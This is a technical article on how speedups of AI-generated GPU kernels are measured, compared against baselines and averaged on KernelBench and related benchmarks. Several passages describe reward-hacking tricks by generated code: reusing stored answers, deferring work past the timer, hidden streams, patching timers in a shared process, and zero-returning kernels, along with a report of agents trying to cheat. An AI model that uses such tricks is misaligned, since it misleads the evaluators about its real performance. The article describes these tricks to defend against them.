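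Using several streams can be a legitimate optimisation. For example, a network with two independent branches may run faster if the GPU processes both at once. METR removed 17 solutions that used streams because it couldn't measure their performance without explicit synchronisation in the code. It had already replaced KernelBench's timing code with a standard tool from the Triton project, but this didn't solve the problem. The removed solutions were not proven to be cheating, and some may have been fast.

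A harness can count this work by waiting for every stream on the GPU to finish before it records the end time. Each wait adds a few microseconds, which matters for short kernels, so the harness can launch 100 runs, wait once at the end and divide the total time by 100.

*ThunderKittens 2.0* (Sul and Ré, 2026) recommends a similar procedure for timing its library of GPU kernels. Sul and Ré launch 100 runs back to back, with one timing event before the first and one after the last. This works well for trusted code, but the closing event would miss unsynchronised work on another stream, so a benchmark for generated code also needs to wait for the whole GPU to finish.

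### Stored results and late outputs

Harnesses usually time a kernel by running it many times on the same inputs. A submission can store its answer on the first call and return it on every later call. If the first call is a warm-up run, the timed runs include no real computation. Without a warm-up, only one of, say, 100 timed runs does the computation, so the average time could be up to 100 times too short.

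To stop a submission from reusing stored answers, the harness can write new values into the input arrays before each timed run, while the clock is stopped. It must also check the outputs of the timed runs. A submission that identifies its inputs by memory address would then return an outdated answer and fail. Rotating among a few fixed sets of inputs isn't enough, because the submission could store an answer for each set during the warm-up.

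A submission can also delay the work until after the timer stops. In Python, it can return an object that looks like an array but computes its values only when other code reads them. The timer stops when the call returns, and the correctness check then triggers the computation. A harness can prevent this by accepting only ordinary PyTorch arrays with their own memory, and by waiting for all GPU work to finish before it stops the timer.

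These defences assume that the submission can't change the harness. But the two often share a Python process, and Python lets a program replace almost any function in that process, including the ones that measure time. Models can also learn such tricks in training. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis et al., 2026) reports timer manipulation among the exploits that got past the verifier in GPU programming competitions, where the evaluation code was public.

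To prevent reward hacking that affects performance, *FlashInfer-Bench* isolates submissions while they run. Process isolation generally means running the submission in a separate process and keeping the reference's answer and the scoring code outside it. This protects the harness from changes, but it doesn't by itself stop a kernel from storing results or using a second stream.

### A fast kernel that produced garbage

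A timer can also correctly record a short time for a kernel that has failed. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes its faulty softmax kernel on AMD's MI300X chip. An agent had fused a matrix multiplication, dropout and softmax into one kernel, timed at 0.020 milliseconds, a 104.89× speedup. The kernel requested too much fast on-chip memory, but Wafer's version of AMD's software reported no error. The garbage output passed the correctness check because the correct values, about 0.00006, were far below the tolerance.

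Wafer writes that the kernel launched and blames two small arrays that didn't fit in the fast memory. This can't fully explain the speed, because the code uses those arrays only in the softmax step, after a matrix multiplication that would take about 0.4 milliseconds even at the chip's peak 32-bit rate. It seems more likely that the kernel never ran and its output array kept its old contents.

Wafer's staff investigated because the speedup looked wrong, but the kernel passed their existing checks again. Those checks ran each kernel several times and compared the timings to detect work on other streams, but they threw away the outputs. Wafer now compares the outputs too, and they must be identical to the last bit when the inputs and random seed are the same. The contents of leftover memory change between runs, so the faulty kernel fails this test.

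Wafer also releases unused memory between runs, so old values are less likely to remain and hide the fault. A newer version of AMD's software rejects the oversized memory request before launch, so the kernel no longer runs.

The equality check can reject valid kernels, because some fast kernels let threads add their partial sums in whatever order they finish, so the rounding differs slightly from run to run. The check can also miss a kernel that reads the reference's answer from memory every time, because its outputs are always the same. A harness therefore still needs to run the new kernel before the reference.

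### Tasks too short to time

Even when the code is honest, launching a kernel takes time. NVIDIA's *Best Practices When Benchmarking CUDA Applications* (2019) gives an average launch latency of 2.61 microseconds, and PyTorch adds further work on the CPU. If a fixed overhead $L$ affects both programs, the measured speedup is

$$\frac{L + T_{\text{baseline}}}{L + T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

where the two $T$ values are the times spent on the computation itself. Suppose the overhead is 8 microseconds, the baseline's computation takes 6 and the kernel's takes 2. The kernel is three times as fast, but the measured speedup is only 14/10, or 1.4×. If the computation were 500 times as long, the measured speedup would be 2.98×.

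Launch overhead can also increase a speedup. In eager mode, a chain of seven operations needs at least seven launches, while a fused kernel needs one. On tiny arrays, the fused kernel can be almost seven times as fast for that reason alone. The saving is real at that size, but the speedup it gives shrinks as the arrays grow.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of Level 1 and 2 tasks ran for only microseconds on an H100, a problem that the kernel engineer Tri Dao had pointed out. For v0.1, the researchers resized the tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds, making the short ones longer and the longest ones shorter. Their examples show how short some of the original tasks were:

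| Task | Original time | Time in v0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square matrix multiplication | 0.347 ms | 3.81 ms | about 11× |
| Batched matrix multiplication | 0.104 ms | 8.47 ms | about 81× |
| ReLU | 0.013 ms | 6.97 ms | about 530× |
| Sum over an axis | 0.0148 ms | 5.41 ms | about 365× |

A launch of 2.61 microseconds would make up a fifth of the original ReLU time, but less than 0.1% of the new one.

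Enlarging the task isn't always an option, because some kernels in real systems run for only microseconds. Arellano's *Where Did My Microseconds Go?* describes a timing error in Wafer's tests of such kernels. The harness timed the reference, compiled the new kernel, which took about 30 seconds, and then timed it. During compilation, the operating system moved the Python process to another CPU core. That core's cache didn't contain the data needed to launch kernels, so the first launches were slow.

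In one test, the reference took 16.39 microseconds. The new kernel took 23.64 microseconds with no warm-up and 18.45 after ten warm-up runs. The harness could therefore have made the kernel look 44% slower than the reference when it was about 13% slower. Arellano calls the kernel 12% faster, which contradicts these timings. This error counts against the model's kernel because the harness times it second.

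Wafer solves this by keeping the process on one core during compilation. In another test, this cut the time without warm-up from 36.07 to 19.34 microseconds. Where that isn't possible, Arellano recommends at least 5,000 warm-up runs, though ten were enough in the example.

### Warm caches and changing clock speeds

A GPU keeps recently used data in a cache, which it can read faster than its main memory. If a harness times a kernel repeatedly on the same small arrays, they stay in the cache after the first run. In a real network, data from other operations may have replaced them by the time the kernel runs, and the kernel would then be slower.

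CUDA has no direct command for clearing this cache. In *CUDA Performance Hot VS Cold Measurement*, leimao suggests writing to a block of memory as large as the cache before each run, which pushes out the old data. Sul and Ré found that explicit clearing noticeably lengthened the measured time, even with correctly placed events. They prefer to rotate among several sets of inputs that together are at least three times the size of the cache, so that each set pushes out the ones before it. The enlarged ReLU task needs neither method because its input takes up about 6.4 gigabytes, roughly 50 times the cache of NVIDIA's B200.

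A warm cache can be as realistic as a cold one, because a layer often reads data that the previous layer has just written. The benchmark should state which condition it measures and use the same condition for both the baseline and the kernel.

Clock speeds vary too, since a GPU slows down when it gets too hot or draws too much power. Sul and Ré noticed that NVIDIA's CUTLASS matrix kernels always seemed to run 100 to 150 trillion operations per second faster than their own. They then discovered that the CUTLASS profiler rounded its input values to whole numbers by default. With whole-number inputs, fewer of the chip's transistors switch on and off, so the chip uses less power and is less likely to slow down.

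They now give every kernel exactly the same random inputs. They also do 500 warm-up runs so that the chip's power use settles, and let the GPU cool briefly between kernels. In their experience, choices about inputs, caches and timers can change a result by up to 10%.

A 10% error can't explain a 100× speedup, but it can change whether a kernel counts towards fast_1. METR counted only speedups above 2% when it reported how many tasks its agents had sped up, because a lower threshold might have included noise.

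Choosing the fastest of many attempts makes the problem worse. If 300 kernels were all exactly as fast as the baseline, and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3%, the luckiest kernel would appear about 9% faster. An evaluator can remove most of this bias by timing the winning kernel again and reporting only the new measurement.

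## The baseline against which speedup is measured

Even with correct output and an accurate timer, the same kernel can count as a gain over one baseline and a loss against another.

Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, give an extreme example from July 2026. The team, from the Chinese company Baidu, entered a contest to write kernels for running language models on NVIDIA's B200 chip. Each task had both a PyTorch reference and a version from FlashInfer, a library of expert-written kernels. One task updates the state of a recurrent layer as a model generates text. An autonomous agent's kernel for it was thousands of times as fast as the reference but slower than FlashInfer's:

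| Program | Time | Speedup over the PyTorch reference | Speedup over FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch reference | about 49 ms | 1× | 0.00014× |
| Agent's kernel | 0.0084 ms | 5,907× | 0.83× |
| FlashInfer | 0.0069 ms | 7,121× | 1× |

The possible baselines for KernelBench are much closer together. They still differ enough to decide whether a model beats PyTorch at all.

### PyTorch's compiler and TF32

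KernelBench's usual baseline is eager mode, but PyTorch has a compiler, torch.compile, which examines a whole chain of operations before running it. Its default back end, Inductor, generates fused Triton kernels for some operations and calls NVIDIA's libraries for others. In max-autotune mode, it also tries several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest.

The other important setting is the reduced-precision mode TF32. According to NVIDIA, a TF32 number has 19 bits: one sign bit, eight exponent bits, which set its scale, and ten mantissa bits, which hold its significant digits. An ordinary 32-bit number has 23 mantissa bits. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly describe TF32 as having a 19-bit mantissa.

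The chip's Tensor Cores round each input to TF32, multiply the rounded numbers exactly and add the products in 32-bit arithmetic. On an A100, the peak rate is eight times that of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 16-bit formats double the TF32 rate. TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplications and convolutions, and the numbers in memory still take 32 bits, so most programs speed up less than eightfold.

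PyTorch enabled TF32 by default from version 1.7 to 1.11, but users complained that it gave confusing results. In one example from PyTorch's developers, multiplying the 1 × 1 matrices 1.0 and 1.0001 gave exactly 1, because TF32 numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. Since version 1.12, matrix multiplication has used full 32-bit precision unless the user turns TF32 on. Convolutions still use TF32 by default because few of the complaints were about them.

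### How a library call becomes a speedup

PyTorch multiplies matrices with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. A generated kernel can call the same library. If the kernel also turns on TF32 while the baseline has it off, the result is a large speedup without any new GPU code.

Suppose cuBLAS needs 5 milliseconds for a multiplication in full precision and 1 millisecond with TF32. Three submissions would then score as follows:

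| Submission | Time | Speedup with baseline TF32 off | Speedup with baseline TF32 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls cuBLAS with TF32 on | 1 ms | 5× | 1× |
| New TF32 kernel | 2 ms | 2.5× | 0.5× |
| Calls cuBLAS with TF32 off | 5 ms | 1× | 0.2× |

The new kernel looks like a success against the first baseline, even though it is half as fast as NVIDIA's at the same precision. The second baseline makes the last submission look five times too slow, when that submission runs the same library code that PyTorch uses by default.

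Zhang and colleagues write that a kernel that merely calls cuBLAS appears to achieve a dramatic speedup. The kernel would also have to enable TF32 to get this speedup, because cuBLAS uses full precision by default. PyTorch's TF32 setting is global, so a submission that changes it could speed up a baseline that runs later in the same process. A harness should therefore set the precision explicitly before each measurement.

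### The fall from 1.43× to 0.88×

Zhang and colleagues scored every kernel under all four combinations of baseline (TF32 off or on) and correctness check (the standard one or the hidden test). With TF32 off and the standard check, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup in May 2026 was 1.43×. With TF32 on and the hidden test, it was 0.88×, and the other six models scored between 0.47× and 0.80×.

The baseline accounts for most of the fall:

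| GPT-5.5's mean speedup | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 off, standard check | 1.37× | 1.67× |
| TF32 off, hidden test | 1.17× | not stated |
| TF32 on, standard check | not stated | 0.88× |
| TF32 on, hidden test | 0.90× | 0.85× |

At Level 2, turning TF32 on lowered the mean speedup by 47%, and the hidden test lowered it by only another 3%. At Level 1, the hidden test lowered it by 15% and TF32 by a further 23%. Many Level 1 tasks are activation functions or losses, which contain no matrix multiplication.

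The new baseline alone affected 53 tasks, or 21.2% of the benchmark, meaning that it cut at least one model's speedup by half or more. The kernel's own time is the same in both comparisons, so

$$\frac{\text{speedup with TF32 on}}{\text{speedup with TF32 off}} = \frac{T_{\text{baseline, TF32 on}}}{T_{\text{baseline, TF32 off}}}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the model. The 21.2% is therefore the share of tasks on which PyTorch became at least twice as fast, not the share of kernels that used TF32 themselves. If the affected tasks account for the whole fall, their baselines became about five times as fast on average, at both Level 1 and Level 2.

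The setting Zhang and colleagues used controls only matrix multiplication, although they say it speeds up convolutions too. Convolutions would already have been using TF32 unless someone had turned it off. This may be why the new baseline affected only six of the 50 networks in Level 3, many of which consist mainly of convolutions.

### A mismatch in the other direction

The corrected baseline may be unfair to some kernels. Level 2 task 94 is a matrix multiplication followed by four steps that need less computation. GPT-5.5's kernel used cuBLAS for the multiplication and fused the other steps, but scored only 0.21×. The baseline probably used TF32 for the multiplication and the kernel did not, like the last submission in the example above. Fusing the other steps could hardly have made the program almost five times slower than PyTorch.

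Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the TF32 baseline penalises models that leave work to cuBLAS, but say this is intended. They argue that practitioners turn TF32 on, so a useful kernel has to beat that setting. However, the models worked from the standard KernelBench prompt, and keeping PyTorch's default precision is a legitimate choice. The developers who got TF32 turned off by default also pointed to users who need the extra digits, such as researchers whose physics models have to obey conservation laws.

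A better comparison would turn TF32 on for both programs, so that a submission that only calls cuBLAS scores about 1×. Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison. The original 1.43× includes the speedup from changing a setting, but 0.88× probably understates how well GPT-5.5's kernels would do at equal precision.

### Gains that remain in BF16

The 16-bit format BF16 offers a way around this problem, because matrix multiplication in BF16 uses Tensor Cores by default. Zhang and colleagues asked the models for new kernels optimised for BF16 and ran both the kernels and the baseline in that format. Five of the seven models then beat PyTorch on average at Level 2:

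| Model | Mean speedup, 32-bit with TF32 baseline | Mean speedup, BF16 | Correct in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85× | 1.63× | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73× | 1.24× | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65× | 1.19× | 77.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.62× | 1.10× | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.57× | 1.08× | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.62× | 0.98× | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60× | 0.81× | 60.8% |

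GPT-5.5 also rose from 0.92× to 1.12× at Level 3, but stayed at 0.90× at Level 1.

Zhang and colleagues argue that fusion helps more in BF16 because the multiplication takes half as long while fusion saves the same amount of memory traffic. But BF16 numbers take half as much memory, so fusion also saves half as much traffic. A simpler explanation for much of the improvement is that the kernel and the baseline use the same precision in BF16, so a kernel that leaves its multiplication to cuBLAS gets the same Tensor Core speed as the baseline.

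The averages cover only correct kernels, and fewer kernels were correct in BF16. GPT-5.5 solved 82 Level 2 tasks in BF16, compared with 96 in 32-bit. The 14 missing kernels can't easily explain its 1.63× mean speedup, because they would have to average about 0.06×, or 17 times slower than PyTorch, to bring the mean down to 1×. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1.08× is much less reliable, because it covers only 37 of the 97 tasks.

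The BF16 test also used a looser tolerance, 0.01 instead of 0.001, which could have allowed some fast but wrong kernels to pass. Zhang and colleagues tested other tolerances only for 32-bit kernels, and their review of suspicious code didn't cover the BF16 ones. An array of zeros passes several Level 1 tasks at a tolerance of 0.01, yet GPT-5.5's average at that level didn't rise. This is weak evidence that the tolerance made little difference, and it doesn't rule out an effect at Level 2.

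Agarwal and colleagues provide better evidence, because they used checks that don't depend on the size of the output. In September 2026, they reported that GPT-5.6's kernels beat PyTorch on 22 of 56 Level 1 tasks in BF16. The median speedup among those 22 was 1.235×, and the highest was 3.057×. These gains are smaller than most headline figures, but they come from stricter tests and a stronger baseline.

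There are also clear gains in 32-bit arithmetic. Even with both corrections, GPT-5.5 beat the baseline on 53% of tasks. For example, its fused seven-step GELU kernel achieved an 8.5× speedup and used about half as much memory as the reference. TF32 makes no difference to this task because it contains no matrix multiplication. A compiled baseline could reduce the speedup, because Inductor is designed to fuse chains of operations like this one.

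### What the compiler already achieves

In *KernelOPT* (September 2026), Poddar, Prasad and colleagues at Red Hat measured how much of a speedup the compiler can provide on its own. Their system uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several roles, including planning each change and writing the code, and profiles the result before the next round. They ran it on all 250 KernelBench tasks on an H200, with torch.compile in max-autotune mode as the main baseline.

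A kernel's speedup over eager mode is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{T_{\text{eager}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}} = \frac{T_{\text{eager}}}{T_{\text{compiled}}} \times \frac{T_{\text{compiled}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

The first factor needs no language model. These are the geometric means, although the two rows that involve eager mode leave out 12 tasks without eager timings:

| Comparison | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
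|---|---|---|---|
| torch.compile over eager mode | 1.22× | 1.56× | 1.43× |
| KernelOPT over eager mode | 1.72× | 1.79× | 1.56× |
| KernelOPT over torch.compile | 1.40× | 1.15× | 1.07× |

At Levels 2 and 3, the compiler alone can provide most of the gain over eager mode. KernelOPT beat torch.compile by more than 3% on only 70 of the 250 tasks. Where it failed, Poddar and colleagues counted the result as 1×, reasoning that a user could fall back on the compiled program. Zhang and colleagues leave failures out of their average, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

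Compiling the baseline doesn't solve the precision problem. Sixteen of the 70 faster kernels use 16-bit inputs or allow TF32, and another leaves the choice to Triton's settings. Those 17 account for 57.4% of the total gain, measured on the logarithmic scale that a geometric mean uses. Counting each of them as 1× lowers the three average speedups over torch.compile to 1.14×, 1.07× and 1.04×. This adjustment may be too harsh, because some of the 17 also skip unnecessary work. The planning agent's prompt warned against TF32 for matrix multiplication, but the coding agent's prompt recommended it.

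The compiler also leaves most wasteful references as they are. KernelOPT's diagonal matrix multiplication ran 88.63 times as fast as the compiled reference.

Speedups can also be misleading when an agent measures a kernel against its own earlier code. On Level 2 task 34, KernelOPT recorded a 30.75× speedup for one kernel over the version its search started from, but the finished program ran at 0.994 times the speed of torch.compile.

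The PyTorch compiler speeds up some operations more than others. Agarwal and colleagues found that it cut the time for one lookup in an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each item, from 0.182 milliseconds in eager mode to 0.044 milliseconds. A kernel that took 0.1 milliseconds would be 1.8 times as fast as eager mode but less than half as fast as compiled PyTorch.

On *SOL-ExecBench*, torch.compile seems to be the easier baseline to beat. In November 2026, Qu and colleagues reported that Amazon's kernels were 11.2 times as fast as torch.compile on 235 problems and 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's own baseline on 209. The two figures aren't exactly comparable because the sets of problems differ. The researchers ran torch.compile in its default mode, and the max-autotune mode might have narrowed the gap.

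### Comparison with expert code

Expert-written kernels are often the hardest baseline to beat. Eager mode can be extremely slow on newer kinds of network, for which specialists have already written fast kernels. In August 2026, *LLM4LLM* reported a 32.79× speedup over eager mode for a small Mamba language model on an H100. The system's kernels were roughly competitive with Mamba's own hand-optimised kernels, and faster in some settings.

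When people guided the agents, Shui and colleagues' retained kernels were between 1.12 and 29.68 times as fast as FlashInfer on all five contest tasks. The agents working alone beat FlashInfer on three tasks and lost on two. On one of those two, their kernel was 10.48 times as fast as PyTorch but only 0.27 times as fast as FlashInfer.

A 29.68× gain over an expert library may partly reflect a library that wasn't well tuned for the contest's input sizes. "Expert" and "hand-written" cover a wide range of quality. The hand-written kernels in Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (February 2026) were lightly adapted tutorial examples, chosen because most engineers start from such code. On matrix multiplication, kernels from two AI tools were about 20–50% slower than those from self-tuning compilers. On layer normalisation, one tool's kernel was 2.6 times as fast as its rivals on one data-centre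 GPU.

### Which baseline is fair?

Zhang and colleagues keep eager mode as the baseline because it matches earlier KernelBench results, torch.compile doesn't work on every program, and beating the compiler is a separate question from beating ordinary PyTorch. They concede that a compiled baseline would make the models look worse at Levels 2 and 3.

The first reason is sound, since nobody can compare a new model with an old one if the baseline has changed. The second is weaker for KernelBench itself, because Poddar and colleagues timed compiled programs for at least 238 of its 250 tasks. The third depends on what the score is for. A benchmark that tracks progress between models can use any fixed baseline, but anyone claiming that a kernel saves time has to compare it with the best program already available.

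The fairest baseline for measuring speedup is probably the one Agarwal and colleagues used. They timed eager mode and torch.compile, added a set of compiled timings recorded earlier on the same hardware, and took the fastest of the three for each task. This prevents a kernel from winning only because one of PyTorch's modes handles that task badly. The harness should then time the chosen program again, as it should when choosing the fastest of many kernels. The comparison should also include expert code wherever a suitable library exists, and every program should use the same precision.

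Poddar and colleagues used about 1,100 GPU-hours to improve on torch.compile by more than 3% on 70 tasks. That much compute can be worthwhile for a kernel that runs constantly on thousands of chips, but a developer with an ordinary model would do better to try torch.compile first.

Even a well-chosen baseline applies only to the GPU on which it was measured. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) ran Triton kernels from several AI systems on six NVIDIA GPUs and timed eager PyTorch again on each one. Overall, 46.6% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch. The share was 18% on the A100 and 76% on the L20, so many kernels that count as speedups on one GPU would count as slowdowns on another.

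## How speedups are averaged

A benchmark produces one speedup for each task, but most readers see only the average. The same kernels can appear to be anything from no faster than the baseline to more than 100 times as fast, depending on the kind of average used. The result also depends on which kernels the evaluator includes.

### Six summaries of the same ten tasks

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ tasks. On task $i$, the baseline takes time $b_i$ and the kernel takes time $k_i$, so the speedup is $s_i = b_i / k_i$. The arithmetic mean $A$ adds the speedups and divides by $N$. The geometric mean $G$ multiplies them and takes the $N$th root:

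$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad G = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} s_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

The median is the middle value when the speedups are sorted. KernelBench's fast_1 metric is the share of tasks with a kernel that is correct and faster than the baseline.

Two other summaries also use the running times. The ratio of total times, $R$, divides the summed baseline time by the summed kernel time. The baseline-weighted mean, $W$, is an arithmetic mean in which each speedup counts in proportion to its task's baseline time:

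$$R = \frac{\sum_i b_i}{\sum_i k_i} \qquad W = \frac{\sum_i b_i s_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

An invented benchmark of ten tasks shows how far these averages can differ. On nine tasks, the baseline and the kernel both take 0.5 milliseconds. The tenth is a degenerate task with figures taken from KernelBench's Level 2 task 83. Its baseline takes 4.27 milliseconds, and its kernel runs 235 times as fast by returning zeros. The last column shows the results if that kernel were ten times faster still.

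| Summary | Tenth kernel at 235× | Tenth kernel at 2,350× |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| fast_1 | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean | 1.73× | 2.17× |
| Ratio of total times | 1.94× | 1.95× |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.4× | 235.9× |
| Baseline-weighted mean | 115× | 1,145× |

The degenerate task barely affects the median, and fast_1 counts it once, however fast the kernel is. Both metrics are just as insensitive to real progress. If a model improved one useful kernel from 1.5× to 10×, fast_1 would not change.

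The ratio of total times is almost the same in both columns because a kernel can't save more time than its baseline took. But the ratio still depends on how long the degenerate task runs. If that task's baseline took 427 milliseconds instead of 4.27, the ratio at a 235× speedup would be about 68×.

### Two ways to weight by running time

The ratio of total times and the baseline-weighted mean use the same weights, yet one gives 1.94× and the other 115×. John, in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, proved that the ratio of total times is a weighted harmonic mean. Let $w_i = b_i / \sum_j b_j$ be task $i$'s share of the baseline time. Since $k_i = b_i / s_i$,

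$$R = \frac{\sum_i b_i}{\sum_i b_i / s_i} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i / s_i} \qquad \text{whereas} \qquad W = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

In the harmonic mean, a kernel's term approaches zero as its speedup grows, so $R$ can't exceed $1/(1 - w_i)$ if the other kernels only match the baseline. The degenerate task takes 48.7% of the baseline time in the example, so the limit is 1.95×. The baseline-weighted mean multiplies the same speedup by 48.7%, so the mean can grow without limit.

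John also showed that an arithmetic mean of speedups equals the ratio of total times if each speedup is weighted by its kernel's running time. The degenerate kernel would then have a weight of 0.4%, because it takes only 0.018 of the 4.518 milliseconds.

The same proof shows that an unweighted arithmetic mean gives the overall speedup for a workload that spends equal time in every new kernel. The degenerate kernel would have to run about 28 times to take as long as one 0.5-millisecond kernel, so a mean of 24.4× describes a program that runs it that many times and each of the nine useful kernels once.

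At least one benchmark uses the wrong kind of weights. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests each kernel on several input sizes and weights each speedup by the baseline's theoretical workload at that size. Han, Guo and colleagues describe the score as a workload-weighted average speedup and want it to favour better algorithms, whose advantage grows with input size.

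The score can also magnify an error. Suppose three input sizes have baseline times in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16, and a kernel matches the baseline on the first two but is wrongly measured as 100× faster on the largest. Han and colleagues' formula gives 76×, while the harmonic version, which equals the ratio of total times, gives 4.1×. The harmonic version would still favour an algorithm that does better on large inputs, since those inputs take most of the time.

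### Three degenerate tasks in a real average

Most kernel benchmarks report a geometric mean. It damps extreme values, but a few of them can still change the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues left out the three Level 2 tasks that always return zero, on which GPT-5.5's speedups were 71×, 34× and 235×. On the other 97, its geometric mean was 0.85×. A calculation from these figures shows what the three tasks would have done:

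$$\left(0.85^{97} \times 71 \times 34 \times 235\right)^{1/100} \approx 0.98$$

Counting three kernels that compute nothing would have made GPT-5.5 look almost as fast as PyTorch. (Its 0.85× average speedup covers only the 96 tasks it solved, but using 96 instead of 97 gives the same rounded result.) An arithmetic mean would have been at least 4.2×, because those three kernels alone would have added 3.4. Fast_1 would have risen only from 64.9% to 66%.

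The 64.9% is surprising next to a mean of 0.85×. GPT-5.5 beat the baseline on 63 of the 96 Level 2 tasks it solved, so its median speedup there was above 1×. For the mean to be 0.85×, the other 33 kernels must have had a geometric mean of 0.62× or lower. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 also beat PyTorch on more than half of the tasks it solved (131 of roughly 243) but averaged 0.88×.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, a slight majority of GPT-5.5's correct kernels were faster than PyTorch, and a minority of much slower ones pulled the mean down. For this model, the results contradict their claim that most kernels were modestly slower and that the low average reflects the typical case. TF32 probably explains some of the slow kernels, since the baseline used it and they did not.

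The choice of summary statistic also changes the ranking of models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third of seven by geometric mean, with 0.61×, but last by fast_1, with 39.7%. Gemini 3 Flash came sixth by geometric mean, with 0.48×, but third by fast_1, with 42.9%.

Some evaluators cap outliers. *AdaExplore* (2026), which describes a search system for kernels, counts any speedup above 10× as 10×. In the ten-task example, this cap would reduce the arithmetic mean from 24.4× to 1.9× and the geometric mean from 1.73× to 1.26×. The degenerate kernel would still have the highest score, and a real 30× improvement would count as only 10×. A cap is useful against errors that nobody has noticed, but it is better to remove a task known to be faulty.

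### The dispute over the geometric mean

In 1986, Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for averaging results expressed as ratios to a reference machine. Its main advantage is that the choice of reference doesn't affect the comparison. If one model's kernels average a 2× speedup over PyTorch and another's average 4× on the same tasks, the second model's kernels average exactly 2× over the first's, whichever baseline is used.

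With the arithmetic mean, a set of kernels and its baseline can each appear faster than the other. *KernelGenBench* (2026) gives the example of two kernels with speedups of 0.5× and 2×, whose arithmetic mean is 1.25×. If the kernels and the baseline swapped places, the speedups would be 2× and 0.5×, and the arithmetic mean would still be 1.25×. The geometric mean is 1× either way.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, accepted that the geometric mean is consistent but called it "consistently wrong", because it doesn't track the time a set of programs takes. In Smith's example, three computers run two programs that do equal amounts of work:

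| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Geometric mean speed (million operations per second) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

The first two computers are equally fast by geometric mean, although the first takes nine times as long to finish. Smith's rule is to add up each computer's times before comparing the computers.

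The example of 0.5× and 2× has the same problem. If each task takes 1 millisecond on the baseline, the kernels take 2 and 0.5 milliseconds. The total rises from 2 to 2.5 milliseconds, so the overall speedup is 0.8×, not the geometric mean of 1×. John argues that a geometric mean suits quantities that multiply, such as the gains of successive stages in an amplifier, whereas the running times of separate programs add up.

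This objection is decisive if the benchmark represents a known workload, but KernelBench does not, because nobody runs its 250 tasks one after another. A ratio of total times would give a 15-millisecond task 15 times the weight of a 1-millisecond task for no practical reason.

For a benchmark whose running times are arbitrary, John would accept an unweighted harmonic mean, which weights the tasks as if every baseline took the same time. This gives 1.11× for the ten-task example. But this mean is extremely sensitive to slow kernels. If nine kernels match the baseline and one runs at 0.01×, the harmonic mean is 0.09×, even though a user could keep the baseline for that task.

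The geometric mean is a reasonable way to compare models on KernelBench once the degenerate tasks are removed. It treats a twofold speedup and a twofold slowdown as equal and opposite. It doesn't predict how much time anyone would save.

A benchmark that tests each task on several input sizes can give equal weight to each task or to each size. *KernelGenBench* takes a geometric mean over the sizes within each operation, then another across operations. Suppose one operation has nine sizes, all at 4×, and another has a single size at 1×. Averaging in two steps gives 2×, but a single geometric mean of all ten results gives 3.5×. The two-step method is better unless the number of sizes reflects how often people use each operation.

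### What happens to failed and slow kernels

An average also depends on how the evaluator treats kernels that fail. A model that fails one of four tasks and reaches 0.5×, 1.2× and 3× on the others could have any of these geometric means:

| Rule | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| Leave out the failed task | 1.22× |
| Count the failed task as 1× | 1.16× |
| Count both the failed task and the 0.5× kernel as 1× | 1.38× |

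Zhang and colleagues leave failed tasks out of the average. The average then measures how fast the correct kernels are, but a model can raise its score by failing on tasks where its kernels would have been slow. GPT-5.5's average rose this way when a stricter tolerance rejected many of its slow kernels.

Averaging speedups over only the correct kernels can also make an improving system appear to get worse. For KernelBenchX, Wang and colleagues tracked GEAK, a system in which a language model writes Triton kernels and revises them over three rounds. The share of the 176 tasks with a correct kernel rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, but the average speedup of correct kernels fell from 1.58× to 1.44×.

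The average fell because it now included the newly correct kernels, which averaged only 1.16×. The kernels that were already correct still averaged 1.58× after the first revision. In one task, the first version failed to compile, the second gave wrong answers, and the third was correct but ran at 0.076 times the speed of PyTorch. Fixing this kernel lowered the average because the average had excluded the broken versions.

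Refinement slightly raises the average speedup over all 176 tasks if every failed task counts as 1×, as it would for a user who could fall back on PyTorch. The average rises from about 1.11× to 1.14× if the published figures are arithmetic means, and from about 1.09× to 1.12× if they are geometric means. Wang and colleagues conclude instead that refinement improves correctness but not performance. Most revisions did repair errors, and few aimed at speed.

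On the same benchmark, four of the five systems produced correct kernels, with average speedups between 1.15× and 1.41×, but the median speedup of all the correct kernels was only 1.0008×.

METR uses the last rule in the table, which counts a task as 1× when every attempt is slower than the reference. This makes sense for someone deciding whether to use the system, because they can keep the reference if the generated kernel is slower. But the average can never fall below 1×, so a model that fails every task gets the same score as one that matches PyTorch on every task. Under this rule, the GPT-5.5 kernels that averaged 0.88× would average more than 1×.

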